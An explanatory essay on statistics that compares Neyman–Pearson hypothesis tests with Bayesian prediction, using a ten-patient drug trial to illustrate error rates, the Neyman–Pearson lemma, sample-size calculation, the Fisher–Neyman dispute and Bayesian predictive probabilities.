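# Neyman–Pearson Tests and Bayesian Prediction: Which Suits Designed Experiments and Which Suits Forecasting

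## The two tasks and the two meanings of probability

A Neyman–Pearson test is a rule for when to reject a hypothesis, fixed before anyone sees the data. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the theory in 1933. People choose these tests for their error rates, meaning how often, over many uses, the rule will reject a true hypothesis or fail to reject a false one. Bayesian prediction is named after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem appeared in 1763, after his death. It combines what a forecaster already knew with new data to give probabilities for observations that nobody has made yet.

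Medicine has a task for each method. A hospital runs a trial of a new drug and uses the result to decide whether to adopt it. Later, a doctor wants to know how likely a new patient is to respond to the drug. The first task requires a choice between two actions, while the second requires a probability. People confuse the two tasks partly because the same data may serve both.

### Ten patients

Suppose ten patients take the drug and eight respond. Suppose also that the response rate, the share of all such patients who would respond, is either 0.5 or 0.8. No real trial has only two possible response rates, but assuming two keeps the arithmetic short.

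The response rate is a parameter, a fixed, unknown quantity on which the probabilities of the data depend. A hypothesis is a statement about this parameter. The null hypothesis is "the rate is 0.5", the old treatment's rate, and the hospital wants to limit the risk of rejecting it falsely. The alternative, which the trial should detect if true, is "the rate is 0.8". The two roles are not interchangeable. Sprenger (2013) explains in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference* that medical researchers usually take "no improvement" as the null because regulators think it worse to admit a useless or harmful drug than to miss a better one.

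The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. There are 45 ways to pick which eight of ten patients respond, so, if patients respond independently of one another:

- at a rate of 0.5, the likelihood is 45 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.044;
- at a rate of 0.8, it is 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.302.

Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.9, so eight responders out of ten are about seven times as probable when the drug works as when it does not.

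That does not make it seven times as probable that the drug works. The two likelihoods do not even add up to 1, and neither is the probability of a hypothesis. Lyons (2013), in *Bayes and Frequentism*, has a memorable illustration of the mistake. Pick a woman at random from the world's population and the chance that she is pregnant is about 3%; pick a pregnant person at random and the chance that she is a woman is 100%. To get from the probability of the data given a hypothesis to the probability of the hypothesis given the data, one needs a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the data. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability after them:

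posterior of a hypothesis = (its prior × its likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses)

Someone who starts out thinking the two rates are equally probable ends with a posterior probability of about 0.87 that the rate is 0.8. Someone who has seen nine in ten such drugs fail, and so starts at 0.1, ends at about 0.43. After seeing the same data from ten patients, the first person thinks the drug probably works and the second thinks it probably does not.

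### Frequency and degree of belief

The 0.8 in this example is a proportion of patients, whereas the 0.87 measures somebody's confidence in a statement about the drug. That confidence can be 0.87 even if there is no group of drugs or patients in which something happens 87% of the time.

Frequentists, the school to which Neyman and Pearson belong, admit only the first kind. Lyons writes that for them a probability is the fraction of essentially identical, independent trials in which something happens, in the limit of a long series of trials. A frequentist will therefore give no probability that the first astronaut on Mars will come home alive, since there is only one such astronaut, or that it rained in Manchester yesterday, since it either did or didn't. Nor will a frequentist give a probability to the statement "the response rate is 0.8", which is also either true or false.

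Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which can apply to any of these and differ from person to person. If I toss a coin and see that it landed tails, my probability for heads is 0%, while yours is 50% if you haven't looked. These probabilities are more than reports of mood because people can bet on them. Someone who gives a statement a 10% probability should be willing to offer odds of nine to one against it, and will lose money if such judgements are poor.

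Bayesians say the frequency definition is circular, because deciding whether trials are "essentially identical" already requires a notion of probability. Frequentists say that beliefs are personal and should not be part of a scientific result. Fred James, a physicist at CERN, points out in his 2003 conference paper *A Unified Approach to Understanding Statistics* that the frequency definition doesn't require anyone to repeat the identical experiment. A collection of different experiments is enough if all are analysed by the same procedure, so the hospital's long run can consist of trials of many different drugs.

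Disagreeing about what probability means does not always change the answer. Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, takes 49 measurements with an average of 10.2 and a known spread, and computes the range 10.2 ± 2/7. A frequentist calls this a 95% confidence interval because 95% of ranges made this way would contain the true value. A Bayesian with a very vague prior says the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Lyons notes that the calculations differ when the parameter has a boundary (a mass cannot be negative) or when the data are small counts, as they are with ten patients.

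A frequentist can say that the next patient's probability of responding is 0.5 if one hypothesis is true and 0.8 if the other is. To get a single figure, the doctor must either pick one rate and proceed as if it were correct, or average the two rates, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which only a Bayesian has.

### What a designed experiment has and a forecast lacks

In a designed experiment, the investigators decide in advance how many patients to enroll, which outcome to count and which analysis to run. They assign treatments at random, so a doctor's hunch doesn't influence who gets the new drug. This lets them calculate the probability of a misleading result, because they know what other results could have occurred and how they would have responded to each. The ten-patient trial is only partly designed. It has no comparison group and takes the old treatment's rate of 0.5 as known,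 whereas a real trial would usually measure that rate on patients assigned at random.

A forecaster seldom has any of this. The next patient is not a random draw from the people in the trial and may be older or sicker. An economist forecasting a recession cannot create more recessions to study, and the conditions that produced the old ones may have gone. Much of what the forecaster knows is indirect. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, uses "indirect evidence" for useful information that does not obviously apply to the question at hand, and gives the clinical trial as his example of direct evidence.

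The two tasks also differ in timing. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026), a paper on comparing the speed of computer programs, distinguishes questions asked before seeing the data from those asked after. Before the trial, the hospital can ask how often it will decide correctly if it adopts the drug whenever eight or more of ten patients respond. After eight have responded, it can ask how probable it is that adopting the drug is right. Frequentist methods fit the first question and Bayesian methods the second. The paper adds that frequentists typically limit the worst-case error across all possible values of the true parameter, while Bayesians minimise the average error, weighting those values by the prior. It also cautions that the split is not strict, since Bayesians can average over results not yet seen and frequentists have ways to account for the particular data observed.

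### Three questions about one result

The biostatistician Richard Royall proposed in 1997 that much of the quarrel comes from confusing three questions. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) lists them as what evidence the data provide, what to believe after seeing the data, and what to do.

The three questions have different answers for the ten patients. The evidence in the data is the likelihood ratio of 6.9, which is the same for everyone who accepts the two hypotheses and the model. Taper, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay (2019), in *Statistical Inference and the Plethora of Probability Paradigms*, repeat Royall's convention that a ratio up to 8 is weak evidence and a higher one is strong, so the trial falls just short of strong evidence. What to believe also depends on the prior, so the two priors give posterior probabilities of 0.87 and 0.43. What to do depends on the stakes as well. A hospital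 might reasonably adopt a cheap, harmless drug at a probability of 0.43 and refuse a toxic one at 0.87.

According to Sprenger, Bayesians start with the question of what to believe and use their answer to address the other two questions, while Neyman and Pearson start with the question of what to do. *Beliefs, decisions and long-term error*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes the same asymmetry, in that a Bayesian can report a posterior with or without a decision rule, but a decision rule is an essential part of a Neyman–Pearson test.

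Ronald Fisher, the geneticist and statistician, wanted his significance test to provide evidence. It is easy to mistake for Neyman and Pearson's test, but it involves only the null hypothesis. It produces a p-value, which is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For eight or more responders at a rate of 0.5, that is about 0.055. A Neyman–Pearson test also needs an alternative hypothesis, and it ends in a decision that its user committed to beforehand. The choice of alternative matters. If the alternative were a response rate of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the p-value would still be 0.055, but the data would now favour the null by more than ten to one, because two failures in ten are very improbable at 0.99. Fisher thought Neyman and Pearson's approach suited industrial quality control but not research, where he held that nobody can measure the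 harm of a wrong conclusion.

*BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a post on the Error Statistics blog, criticizes Royall's scheme but concedes that it sounds sensible "at first" and expresses amazement at how many statisticians and philosophers have accepted it. Taper and colleagues accept the scheme and add a fourth question, which is which of two models predicts more accurately. They answer it with the Akaike information criterion, which compares models without requiring a prior. Someone can therefore agree that the method should depend on the question without agreeing that prediction requires Bayesian methods.

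### The common view, and who holds it

The common view combines two claims, neither of which implies the other. The first is that the Neyman–Pearson test has the clearer advantage for decisions from designed experiments, because its error rates hold regardless of what anyone believed beforehand and the design makes those rates trustworthy. The second is that Bayesian prediction has the advantage for forecasting, because it gives the probability the forecaster wants and can draw on knowledge from outside the data.

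Versions of this division are easy to find. *I declare the Bayesian vs. Frequentist debate over for data scientists* (2014), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, assigns frequentist methods to a casino and Bayesian methods to a baseball team that does not want to overpay for players who have merely been lucky. Steinhardt's *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* instead recommends Bayesian methods when one has a good prior and good average performance is enough, and frequentist methods when one has no such prior or needs a guarantee. This differs from the division between experiments and forecasts, because some experiments have excellent priors and some forecasts, such as those of floods, need guarantees.

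Habit also influences which method researchers use. Particle physicists have historically favoured frequentist methods, while astrophysicists more often use Bayesian ones, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026). This loosely fits the common view, since particle physicists design their colliders and astrophysicists mostly observe what they can't control. But *Practical Statistics for Particle Physicists* (2016), which holds that both approaches are necessary, reports that most particle physicists justify their preference by calling frequentist methods objective. That argument is about science in general rather than experiments in particular.

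James makes the most developed case for using both methods. He argues that each school forbids something physicists need. Strict Bayesians cannot use Pearson's chi-square test, which checks whether data fit a hypothesis without specifying an alternative, and strict frequentists cannot reason from prior belief, which everyone does daily. This shows that both methods are useful, but not which task each one suits. His better argument is that neither method's output can be converted into the other's. A procedure's error rates depend on results that did not occur, so they cannot be calculated from the betting odds on two hypotheses, and calculating the odds from error rates requires a prior.

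James gives the example of many laboratories measuring a particle's mass when the true value is close to zero. For their results to average out correctly, some must be negative, so those laboratories will publish values they know to be impossible. This is right for the collection as a whole but absurd for anyone betting on a single result. James concludes, "If you want to bet, use the Bayesian approach," and recommends a frequentist approach for getting the whole collection right.

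He then applies this to medicine. A research team comparing influenza drugs should publish error rates and confidence intervals. A doctor who reads their report and is treating a patient should use Bayesian decision theory, because the doctor has to choose the best treatment for that patient. The doctor will bring prior beliefs to that decision and does not want the researchers' beliefs mixed into the report.

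This supports the first half of the common view less than it seems to, although it is often taken to support both. James's researchers only report results. He treats decisions as Bayesian, and his own example is a planned experiment in which physicists with money for one detector must build it for the mass they believe the undiscovered particle has. By that reasoning, a hospital choosing whether to adopt a drug should also consult its priors. A defender of the first claim has to show that error rates should govern the decision itself, and the obvious way is to point out that some deciders face a long series of cases. Drug regulators do, and so does the music-streaming company Spotify, which argues in *Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing* (2026) as a firm that runs one experiment after another on its product.

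Others reject the division outright. In *On the future of astrostatistics* (2012), the astronomer Thomas Loredo relays the worry that if statisticians switch schools to suit the problem, the two schools can disagree even on simple problems, and someone then has to decide which is right. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) challenges the first claim in clinical trials, where it ought to be safest. It plans a trial by maximising expected utility, the average benefit of the eventual decision weighted by how probable each outcome is, and finds that in standard sample-size problems this also produces good error rates. It argues that the Bayesian and frequentist calculations in those problems are the same calculation written in two ways, and that the real disagreement is over whether a trial's designers should aim at the benefit or at the error rates.

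## How a Neyman–Pearson test works

The 1933 theory starts from a disagreement between two French mathematicians. Joseph Bertrand had asked whether a group of stars that look close together from Earth form a real system. The usual method was to calculate the probability of such a grouping if the stars lay at random, and to reject chance as the explanation if that probability was very small. Bertrand thought no test of this kind could be reliable, but Émile Borel thought one could be if the investigator tested a suitable feature of the data.

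Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, agree with Bertrand that a small probability does not by itself point to a cause other than chance, because any exact arrangement of stars is extremely improbable, even one that arises by chance. They write that no test based on probability "can by itself provide any valuable evidence" that a particular hypothesis is true or false.

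Neyman and Pearson instead propose looking for "rules to govern our behaviour" towards hypotheses, chosen so that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong." One such rule is to calculate a number from the data and reject the hypothesis if the number exceeds a fixed limit. Following the rule doesn't reveal whether a particular hypothesis is true. But it is often possible to prove that people who follow it will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and will reject false ones often enough to be useful. In this sense, Neyman and Pearson agree with Borel that good tests exist.

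### Two kinds of error

The hospital with ten patients can make two kinds of error. If the drug's response rate is 0.5, no better than the old treatment's, the hospital may still reject that hypothesis and adopt the drug. This is a Type I error, and its probability is α. If the rate is 0.8, the hospital may fail to reject 0.5 and miss a good drug. This is a Type II error, and its probability is β. The power of the test is 1 − β, the probability of detecting the better rate if it is real.

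Neyman and Pearson compare the choice between these risks to a problem of Laplace's about how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but Neyman and Pearson leave the investigator to decide how to balance them.

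In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) adopts the convention that the Type I error is whichever error is more important to avoid. His example is a food additive that may cause cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid a false verdict that the additive is carcinogenic, and so tests the hypothesis that it is harmless. A consumer would rather test the hypothesis that it is carcinogenic, and would want a very small probability of rejecting that hypothesis by mistake. After a small experiment on mice, both might be unable to reject their hypotheses.

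Choosing α does not settle which results should lead to rejection. Suppose the hospital rejects the rate of 0.5 if eight or more patients respond. At that rate, all 1,024 possible sequences of responses and failures are equally probable. Of these, 45 have eight responders, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so α is 56/1024, or about 0.055. If the hospital instead rejects 0.5 when two or fewer patients respond, α is the same by symmetry. But if the true rate is 0.8, the hospital will correctly reject 0.5 about 68% of the time with the first rule and less than 0.01% of the time with the second.

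Nobody would use the second rule here, but in harder problems the right choice is less obvious. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, says that Fisher never asked why one should use his test statistics rather than others. Neyman and Pearson answered that question by requiring an alternative hypothesis and looking for the rule with the most power among all those with an acceptable α.

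### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose there are just two hypotheses, and each gives an exact probability for every possible result. A test can then reject the null hypothesis whenever the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null reaches some cutoff. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same or a lower α has more power.

The hospital chooses a list of results that will lead it to reject the null hypothesis. Adding a result to the list raises the Type I error rate by the probability of that result under the null, and raises the power by its probability under the alternative. To get the most power for a fixed Type I error rate, the hospital should start with the results that have the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability under the alternative divided by the probability under the null.

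The proof compares two lists of results. List R contains every result whose likelihood ratio is at least some number k. List S is any other list whose Type I error rate is no higher than R's. Results on both lists contribute equally to the two rules, so we can set them aside and compare the rest.

1. Each result found only on R is at least k times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Together, these results therefore add at least k times as much power as they cost in Type I error.
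2. Each result found only on S has a ratio below k, or else it would be on R. Together, these results add no more than k times as much power as they cost.
3. The results found only on S cost no more in total than those found only on R, because S as a whole costs no more than R and the shared results cost the same.

Putting these together gives

power from R only ≥ k × cost of R only ≥ k × cost of S only ≥ power from S only.

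Putting the shared results back adds the same power to both sides, so R has at least as much power as S. Neyman and Pearson's proof uses the same comparison of overlapping regions, with integrals instead of sums.

For the ten patients, each additional responder multiplies the likelihood ratio by four. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the ratio is high enough is therefore the same as rejecting it when enough patients respond.

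| Reject 0.5 if the number of responders is | Likelihood ratio at the lowest such number | α | Power if the rate is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 1.7 | 0.172 | 0.879 |
| 8 or more | 6.9 | 0.055 | 0.678 |
| 9 or more | 27.5 | 0.011 | 0.376 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.001 | 0.107 |

The lemma guarantees that no rule with an α of 56/1024 or less has more power than "eight or more", even a rule that uses the order in which patients responded. Each move down the table lowers both α and power. With only ten patients, the hospital can't have both a small α and high power.

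The lemma is also useful when the best test is not the obvious one. Neyman and Pearson consider five measurements whose true average is known, and test whether their spread is larger than a stated value. According to the lemma, the best test measures the spread around the known true average, not around the average of the five measurements, which is the more obvious choice. When the spread is really twice the stated value and α is 0.01, the best test fails to detect the larger spread 42% of the time, compared with 49% for the obvious test.

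No row of the table has an α of exactly 0.05. The hospital could achieve it by always rejecting at nine or ten responders and, at eight, drawing lots to reject with a probability of about 0.89. In *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?* (1992), the philosopher Deborah Mayo notes that such "mixed" tests are awkward. They can improve long-run error rates, so someone who judges tests by those rates alone has trouble objecting to them. Yet few people would want to decide by lot whether a drug works. Lehmann advises reporting the test's actual α.

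### Power and the size of a study

A power of 0.68 means that the hospital will miss a drug with a response rate of 0.8 about one time in three. To miss such a drug less often at the same α, the hospital needs more patients, and the error rates determine how many.

A more realistic trial compares average blood pressure in two groups, or arms, of n patients each. We assume the readings follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. The investigators want to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. They choose an α of 0.025 and a power of 90%. The test is one-sided, meaning they will reject "no difference" only if the new drug does better.

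The difference between the two averages varies from trial to trial by chance. Its own standard deviation, the standard error, is √(2/n) times that of the individual patients, so it shrinks as the trial grows. Two requirements then fix n:

- If the drug does nothing, the difference should exceed the cutoff only 2.5% of the time. On a bell curve, this puts the cutoff 1.96 standard errors above zero.
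- If the drug works as hoped, the difference should exceed the cutoff 90% of the time. This puts the true improvement 1.28 standard errors above the cutoff.

The true improvement must therefore be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors above zero. Setting 0.5 equal to 3.24 × √(2/n) gives n = 2 × 3.24² ÷ 0.5², or just over 84, so the trial needs 85 patients in each arm. Estimating the standard deviation from the data adds about one more patient per arm. With 80% power, the trial would need 63 per arm. To detect an improvement half as large with 90% power, the investigators would need 337 per arm, about four times as many as the original 85.

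Investigators who skip this calculation can waste their effort. Neyman describes experiments with an α of 0.01 and a 0.02 chance of detecting a large effect, and says they are not worth performing. The remedies are to change the design, find a more powerful test, accept a higher α or collect more observations.

Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, rejects the idea of "errors of the second kind" and lists the phrase among three that he says misled mathematicians without experience of natural science. He objects that nobody can calculate the frequency of such errors from the null hypothesis alone, because it depends on how far the truth is from the null. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, agrees that the null alone is not enough for this calculation, but replies that a testing problem makes sense only if it includes the alternatives, and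 that scientists designing an experiment usually have some in mind.

Neyman also had an example from Fisher's own field, agriculture. Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates recommended experiments that varied several fertilisers at once. The effect of nitrogen may depend on the amount of phosphate, and statisticians call this dependence an interaction. If a test found no significant interaction, Fisher and Yates proceeded as though there was none, even though Yates wrote that negligible interactions were rather rare. Some of these experiments repeated each combination of treatments three times or fewer. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with three repetitions, Type II errors could produce entirely misleading results far more often than the significance level suggested. This is a good argument for calculating power, because Fisher and Yates assumed there was no interaction when their experiments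 had little chance of detecting one.

### When a hypothesis covers many possibilities

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to simple hypotheses, which give an exact probability for every result. An example is "the response rate is 0.8". Most real hypotheses are composite, such as "the response rate is above 0.5", which covers infinitely many rates.

Sometimes the choice of alternative does not change the test. For any rate above 0.5, the likelihood ratio rises with the number of responders, so the lemma always gives a rule that rejects the null hypothesis when the number of responders reaches a cutoff. "Eight or more" is the most powerful rule for its α whether the true rate is 0.6 or 0.9, and statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. It is still weak at detecting small improvements. Its power is 0.17 at a true rate of 0.6, 0.38 at 0.7, 0.68 at 0.8 and 0.93 at 0.9.

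Suppose the drug might also do harm, so the alternative is "the rate is not 0.5". If the true rate is 0.2, the best rule is to reject at two or fewer responders, the rule that looked absurd earlier. That rule has almost no power at 0.8, and rejecting at eight or more has almost none at 0.2. No single rule is best against both, so no uniformly most powerful test exists.

The hospital has to compromise. If it rejects at eight or more and also at two or fewer, α doubles to about 0.11. If it rejects only at nine or more and at one or fewer, α is about 0.02, but the power at 0.8 drops to 0.38. Neyman and Pearson faced the same difficulty when testing an average that might be too high or too low. For such cases they suggested comparing the likelihood of the null hypothesis with that of whichever alternative fits the data best. They thought this gave sensible tests but did not claim that it gave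 a single best test.

The null hypothesis can be composite too. In the blood-pressure trial, "no difference" doesn't specify how much patients vary, and investigators want α to be the same whatever that variation is. The t test, which the statistician known as "Student" published in 1908, achieves this when the variation is the same in both arms. Lehmann reports that no acceptable test keeps α exactly constant when the variation may differ between arms, but that some approximations are close enough for practical purposes. In that case, the guarantee is approximate even if the investigators do everything right.

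### Doing without prior probabilities

Neyman and Pearson deliberately left the probability that a hypothesis is true out of these calculations. They remark that when one rule is best against every alternative, even precise knowledge of the alternatives' prior probabilities could not produce a better test. A hospital that thinks big improvements are rare may want a different α, depending on its priors and the consequences of each kind of error, but it should still use the same rule for any given α.

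In a second paper that year, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) ask which useful statements a statistician can make that hold whatever the prior probabilities are. Their limit on Type I errors is one. Suppose a hospital tests many drugs with the "eight or more" rule. If nine in ten of them are no better than the old treatment, it will wrongly adopt a drug in about 4.9% of its trials. If only half are no better, the figure is about 2.7%. It can't exceed 5.5% whatever the proportion, although the share of adopted drugs that are no better than the old treatment does depend on that proportion.

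Lehmann says that Fisher, Neyman and Pearson were all very hostile to Bayesian testing and wanted to free hypothesis testing from the need to assume a prior. In a 1962 paper that Mayo quotes, Pearson says that if he tried to state prior probabilities, he would be guessing and might give widely different ones for the same hypotheses at different times. He doubted that putting such vague ideas at the foundation of the mathematics would help him think clearly.

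These are reasons for wanting a method that works without priors, but they don't show that someone with a good prior should ignore it. Neyman accepted using a prior in some cases. In the 1977 paper, he describes a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients. He says that if the clinic knew the distribution of true levels among them, it could use Bayes' theorem to improve its estimate for each patient, though the difficulty was finding that distribution.

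### Inductive behaviour

Neyman and Pearson's work began as an attempt to make sense of Fisher's. *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (2018) quotes the statistician David Cox as saying that Fisher was still writing encouragingly to Neyman in 1932. Relations soured after Fisher strongly disapproved of a paper by Neyman on experimental design, and Cox thinks working in the same building at University College London made things worse.

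Neyman and Fisher came to disagree mainly about what it means to reject a hypothesis. Neyman thought it meant taking an action. In his 1950 textbook, quoted in Lehmann's *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy* (1995), he wrote that accepting a hypothesis means only deciding to take action A rather than action B, and does not require anyone to believe the hypothesis. He called this "inductive behaviour", whereas Fisher thought scientists could draw conclusions from data by "inductive reasoning".

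Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, discusses one of Fisher's own examples. Fisher had analysed the coat colours of mice from several kinds of cross, found a p-value below 0.01, and concluded that the departures from the expected proportions were "not fortuitous". Neyman replies that this doesn't follow, since a p-value that small will turn up about once in a hundred times even when the hypothesis is true. In his view, Fisher took a calculated risk, rather than making a deduction, when he decided to behave from then on as if the departures were real.

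Neyman is right that the conclusion doesn't follow deductively. But Fisher never said it did, since he held that inductive reasoning yields uncertain conclusions. They disagreed about whether inductive reasoning exists, or whether there is only deduction followed by a decision.

Fisher replied that Neyman had confused science with acceptance sampling, a form of quality control in which a buyer inspects a few items from each batch and returns the whole batch if too many are defective. Mistakes cost the buyer money, and the aim is to limit the total cost over many batches. In a passage Mayo quotes, Fisher linked the confusion to the Soviet Union, where pure science was supposed to serve the five-year plan, and to the United States, where people easily mistook drawing correct conclusions for speeding up production.

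He also complained that no scientist uses one fixed significance level "from year to year, and in all circumstances". This was unfair to Neyman and Pearson, who had told investigators to choose their own balance between the errors. Fisher himself had called 5% "usual and convenient". In a 1978 letter to Neyman, which Lehmann found in an archive, Pearson says that they would not have thought so readily of controlling the Type I error without Fisher's tables of 5% and 1% levels.

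In the 1977 paper, Neyman had already made James's point that the long run can consist of different experiments, and had worked out the resulting error rate. If astronomers, biologists and traffic engineers each choose their own α, the proportion of true hypotheses they reject will be close to the average of those αs. This follows from the laws of probability, provided the tests are independent and their assumptions hold. This result explains what a scientific community gains from such tests, but not what one astronomer should conclude from one result.

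Fisher's objection weakens the common view less than it might seem. A hospital must either adopt a drug or decline it, much as the buyer must accept or return a batch. The objection is stronger against a laboratory that uses the same test to find out whether an effect exists.

### What Pearson thought

Pearson didn't accept that the theory was about behaviour. Much of the evidence Mayo gathers for this comes from a short reply to Fisher that Pearson published in 1955. In it, Pearson recalls that some of the early ideas came to him as he sat on a gate overlooking an experimental plot of blackcurrants, trying to express mathematically what scientists need from a test. He says he and Neyman had always agreed with Fisher that a test in science is "a means of learning". He ends by noting that Fisher's last criticism concerned inductive behaviour, which was "Professor Neyman's field rather than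 mine."

In a 1947 paper, Pearson considered two kinds of armour-piercing naval shell. Two of twelve shells of one kind failed to pierce a plate, as did five of eight of the other. One way of analysing the data gives a probability of 0.052 for a difference at least this large arising by chance, and another gives 0.025. Someone who rejects automatically at 5% would therefore reach opposite decisions depending on the analysis. Pearson thought either figure raised considerable doubt that the two kinds were equally good, and wrote that no responsible statistician would follow an automatic rule in such a case.

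He also explained why he wanted error probabilities if he was not interested in the long run for its own sake. In his account, one first ranks the possible results by how strongly each would incline a person to reject the hypothesis, for instance by likelihood ratio, and then calculates how often results that extreme would occur if the hypothesis were true. Mayo compares this to marking an exam. A score of 65% is weak evidence that a student knows the material if people who know only a fifth of it often get 65% too. Mayo has developed this idea into a theory of severe testing.

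The evidence is strongest for Pearson's later views, since most of it dates from 1947 or after. For the earlier period, Mayo cites the first joint paper, *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), which warns against thoughtlessly rejecting a hypothesis whenever a p-value falls below a cutoff. Neyman notes at the end that Pearson did much of the work alone. But Pearson also put his name to the 1933 passage about rules of behaviour, and a footnote in the second paper of that year already mentions inspection in mass production. In 1974 he conceded that he and Neyman should have clearly distinguished the behavioural interpretation from the evidential one.

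### One theory or two

Neyman did not always write as if tests were only about behaviour. Lehmann's 1995 paper quotes a 1961 study of galaxies that Neyman wrote with three colleagues. They report "strong evidence" that at least some clusters of galaxies are unstable, and put the chance of error in saying so at less than one in a hundred. They add that there is no such evidence if they leave out some outlying measurements. An astronomer can't do anything to a cluster of galaxies, so the only action to decide on is what to say about it. Lehmann concludes that Neyman went too far in denying that the outcome of a test has any bearing on what to believe.

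Lehmann's 1993 paper argues that the theories of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson are complementary in practice. Investigators can report a p-value, as Fisher wanted, and also say whether it falls below a level they chose in advance. They can calculate power when they plan the study, which Fisher refused to do. For many common problems, the two theories lead to the same test.

Fisher's approach and the Neyman–Pearson approach often lead to different tests because they consider different sets of repetitions. Lehmann illustrates this with an example of Cox's. A laboratory tosses a coin to decide whether to measure something with a precise instrument or with one that is half as precise, and it knows which one it used. The test with the most power over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the coin toss, will have an α above 5% with one instrument and below 5% with the other, averaging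 5%. Fisher would insist on 5% for the instrument actually used, because the measurements that the other one might have produced are irrelevant to this result.

Lehmann would side with Neyman and Pearson if the laboratory were inspecting batches of goods, and with Fisher if it were investigating a scientific question. In either case, α and power have no meaning until the investigator decides which repetitions they are calculated over. Lehmann calls the lack of clear principles for that decision a fundamental gap in the theory, and doubts that any general rule could fill it.

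## How Bayesian prediction works

A Bayesian doctor can average the ten-patient trial's two possible response rates to get a single probability for the next patient. For someone who began by thinking the rates equally probable, the posterior weights are 0.87 and 0.13, so the chance that the next patient responds is

0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.76

The person who had seen nine in ten such drugs fail gets 0.63 by the same calculation. Each person's figure is the probability at which they should be willing to bet that the next patient will respond. It is not an estimate of the response rate, which both people believe is either 0.5 or 0.8.

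A predictive distribution gives such an averaged probability to every possible future observation. If the parameter can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | x) dθ

Here x is the data, y is the future observation and θ is the parameter. For each value of θ, the forecaster multiplies the probability of y given that value by the value's posterior probability, then adds up the results. The formula assumes that x provides no further information about y once θ is known. That is reasonable for separate patients but not for the weather, since tomorrow's temperature depends on today's even if every parameter is known.

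The alternative to Bayesian prediction is a plug-in prediction, p(y | θ̂), where θ̂ is the best estimate of the parameter. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe this as the standard frequentist approach. The Bayesian predictive distribution is a rule for learning about the next observation from the available information, and Fortini and Petrone warn against reading it as a description of the physical process that produces that observation.

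### The next patients

Now let the response rate take any value between 0 and 1, and suppose the doctor has a uniform prior, which makes all these values equally probable. Eight responders and two failures have a likelihood proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)². The posterior is therefore 495 θ⁸(1 − θ)², where the 495 makes the total probability equal to 1. To predict the next patient, the doctor multiplies this by θ and integrates:

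495 × ∫ θ⁹(1 − θ)² dθ = 495/660 = 0.75

The plug-in prediction is 0.8, the proportion who responded in the trial. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian prediction after r responders among n patients is (r + 1)/(n + 2), as if the doctor had already seen one patient respond and one fail. Here that is 9/12, or 0.75. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the predictive distribution for this kind of yes-or-no data to a 1774 memoir by Laplace.

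The Bayesian probability that the next two patients both respond is 9/12 × 10/13 = 0.577. The first patient responds with probability 9/12, or 0.75. A response is further evidence for the drug, so it raises the probability for the second patient to 10/13. Squaring 0.75 would omit this update and give 0.5625. The plug-in estimate is higher, at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In these comparisons, the prior pulls the prediction towards a half, and uncertainty about the rate makes extreme results for a group of patients more probable. We can separate these two effects by trying other priors.

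Robert and Rousseau (2018), in *On Bayesian Data Analysis*, point out that a uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because a prior that is uniform for the drug's response rate θ is not uniform for its log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)). The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a formula in 1939 that avoids this problem by giving equivalent priors whichever scale one uses. Robert and Rousseau also describe a prior that researchers built from earlier studies of how often a contaminated chicken spreads contamination in a household. It centres on 0.5 and gives a 95% probability to values between 0.27 and 0.73. A doctor with equally strong knowledge of similar drugs would in effect add sixteen earlier patients to the data, eight of whom responded.

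| Prior for the response rate | Next patient responds | Next two both respond | Half or fewer of the next ten respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform for the rate | 0.750 | 0.577 | 0.140 |
| Jeffreys | 0.773 | 0.612 | 0.116 |
| Uniform for the log-odds | 0.800 | 0.655 | 0.091 |
| Worth sixteen earlier patients | 0.615 | 0.387 | 0.348 |
| None (plug-in) | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.033 |

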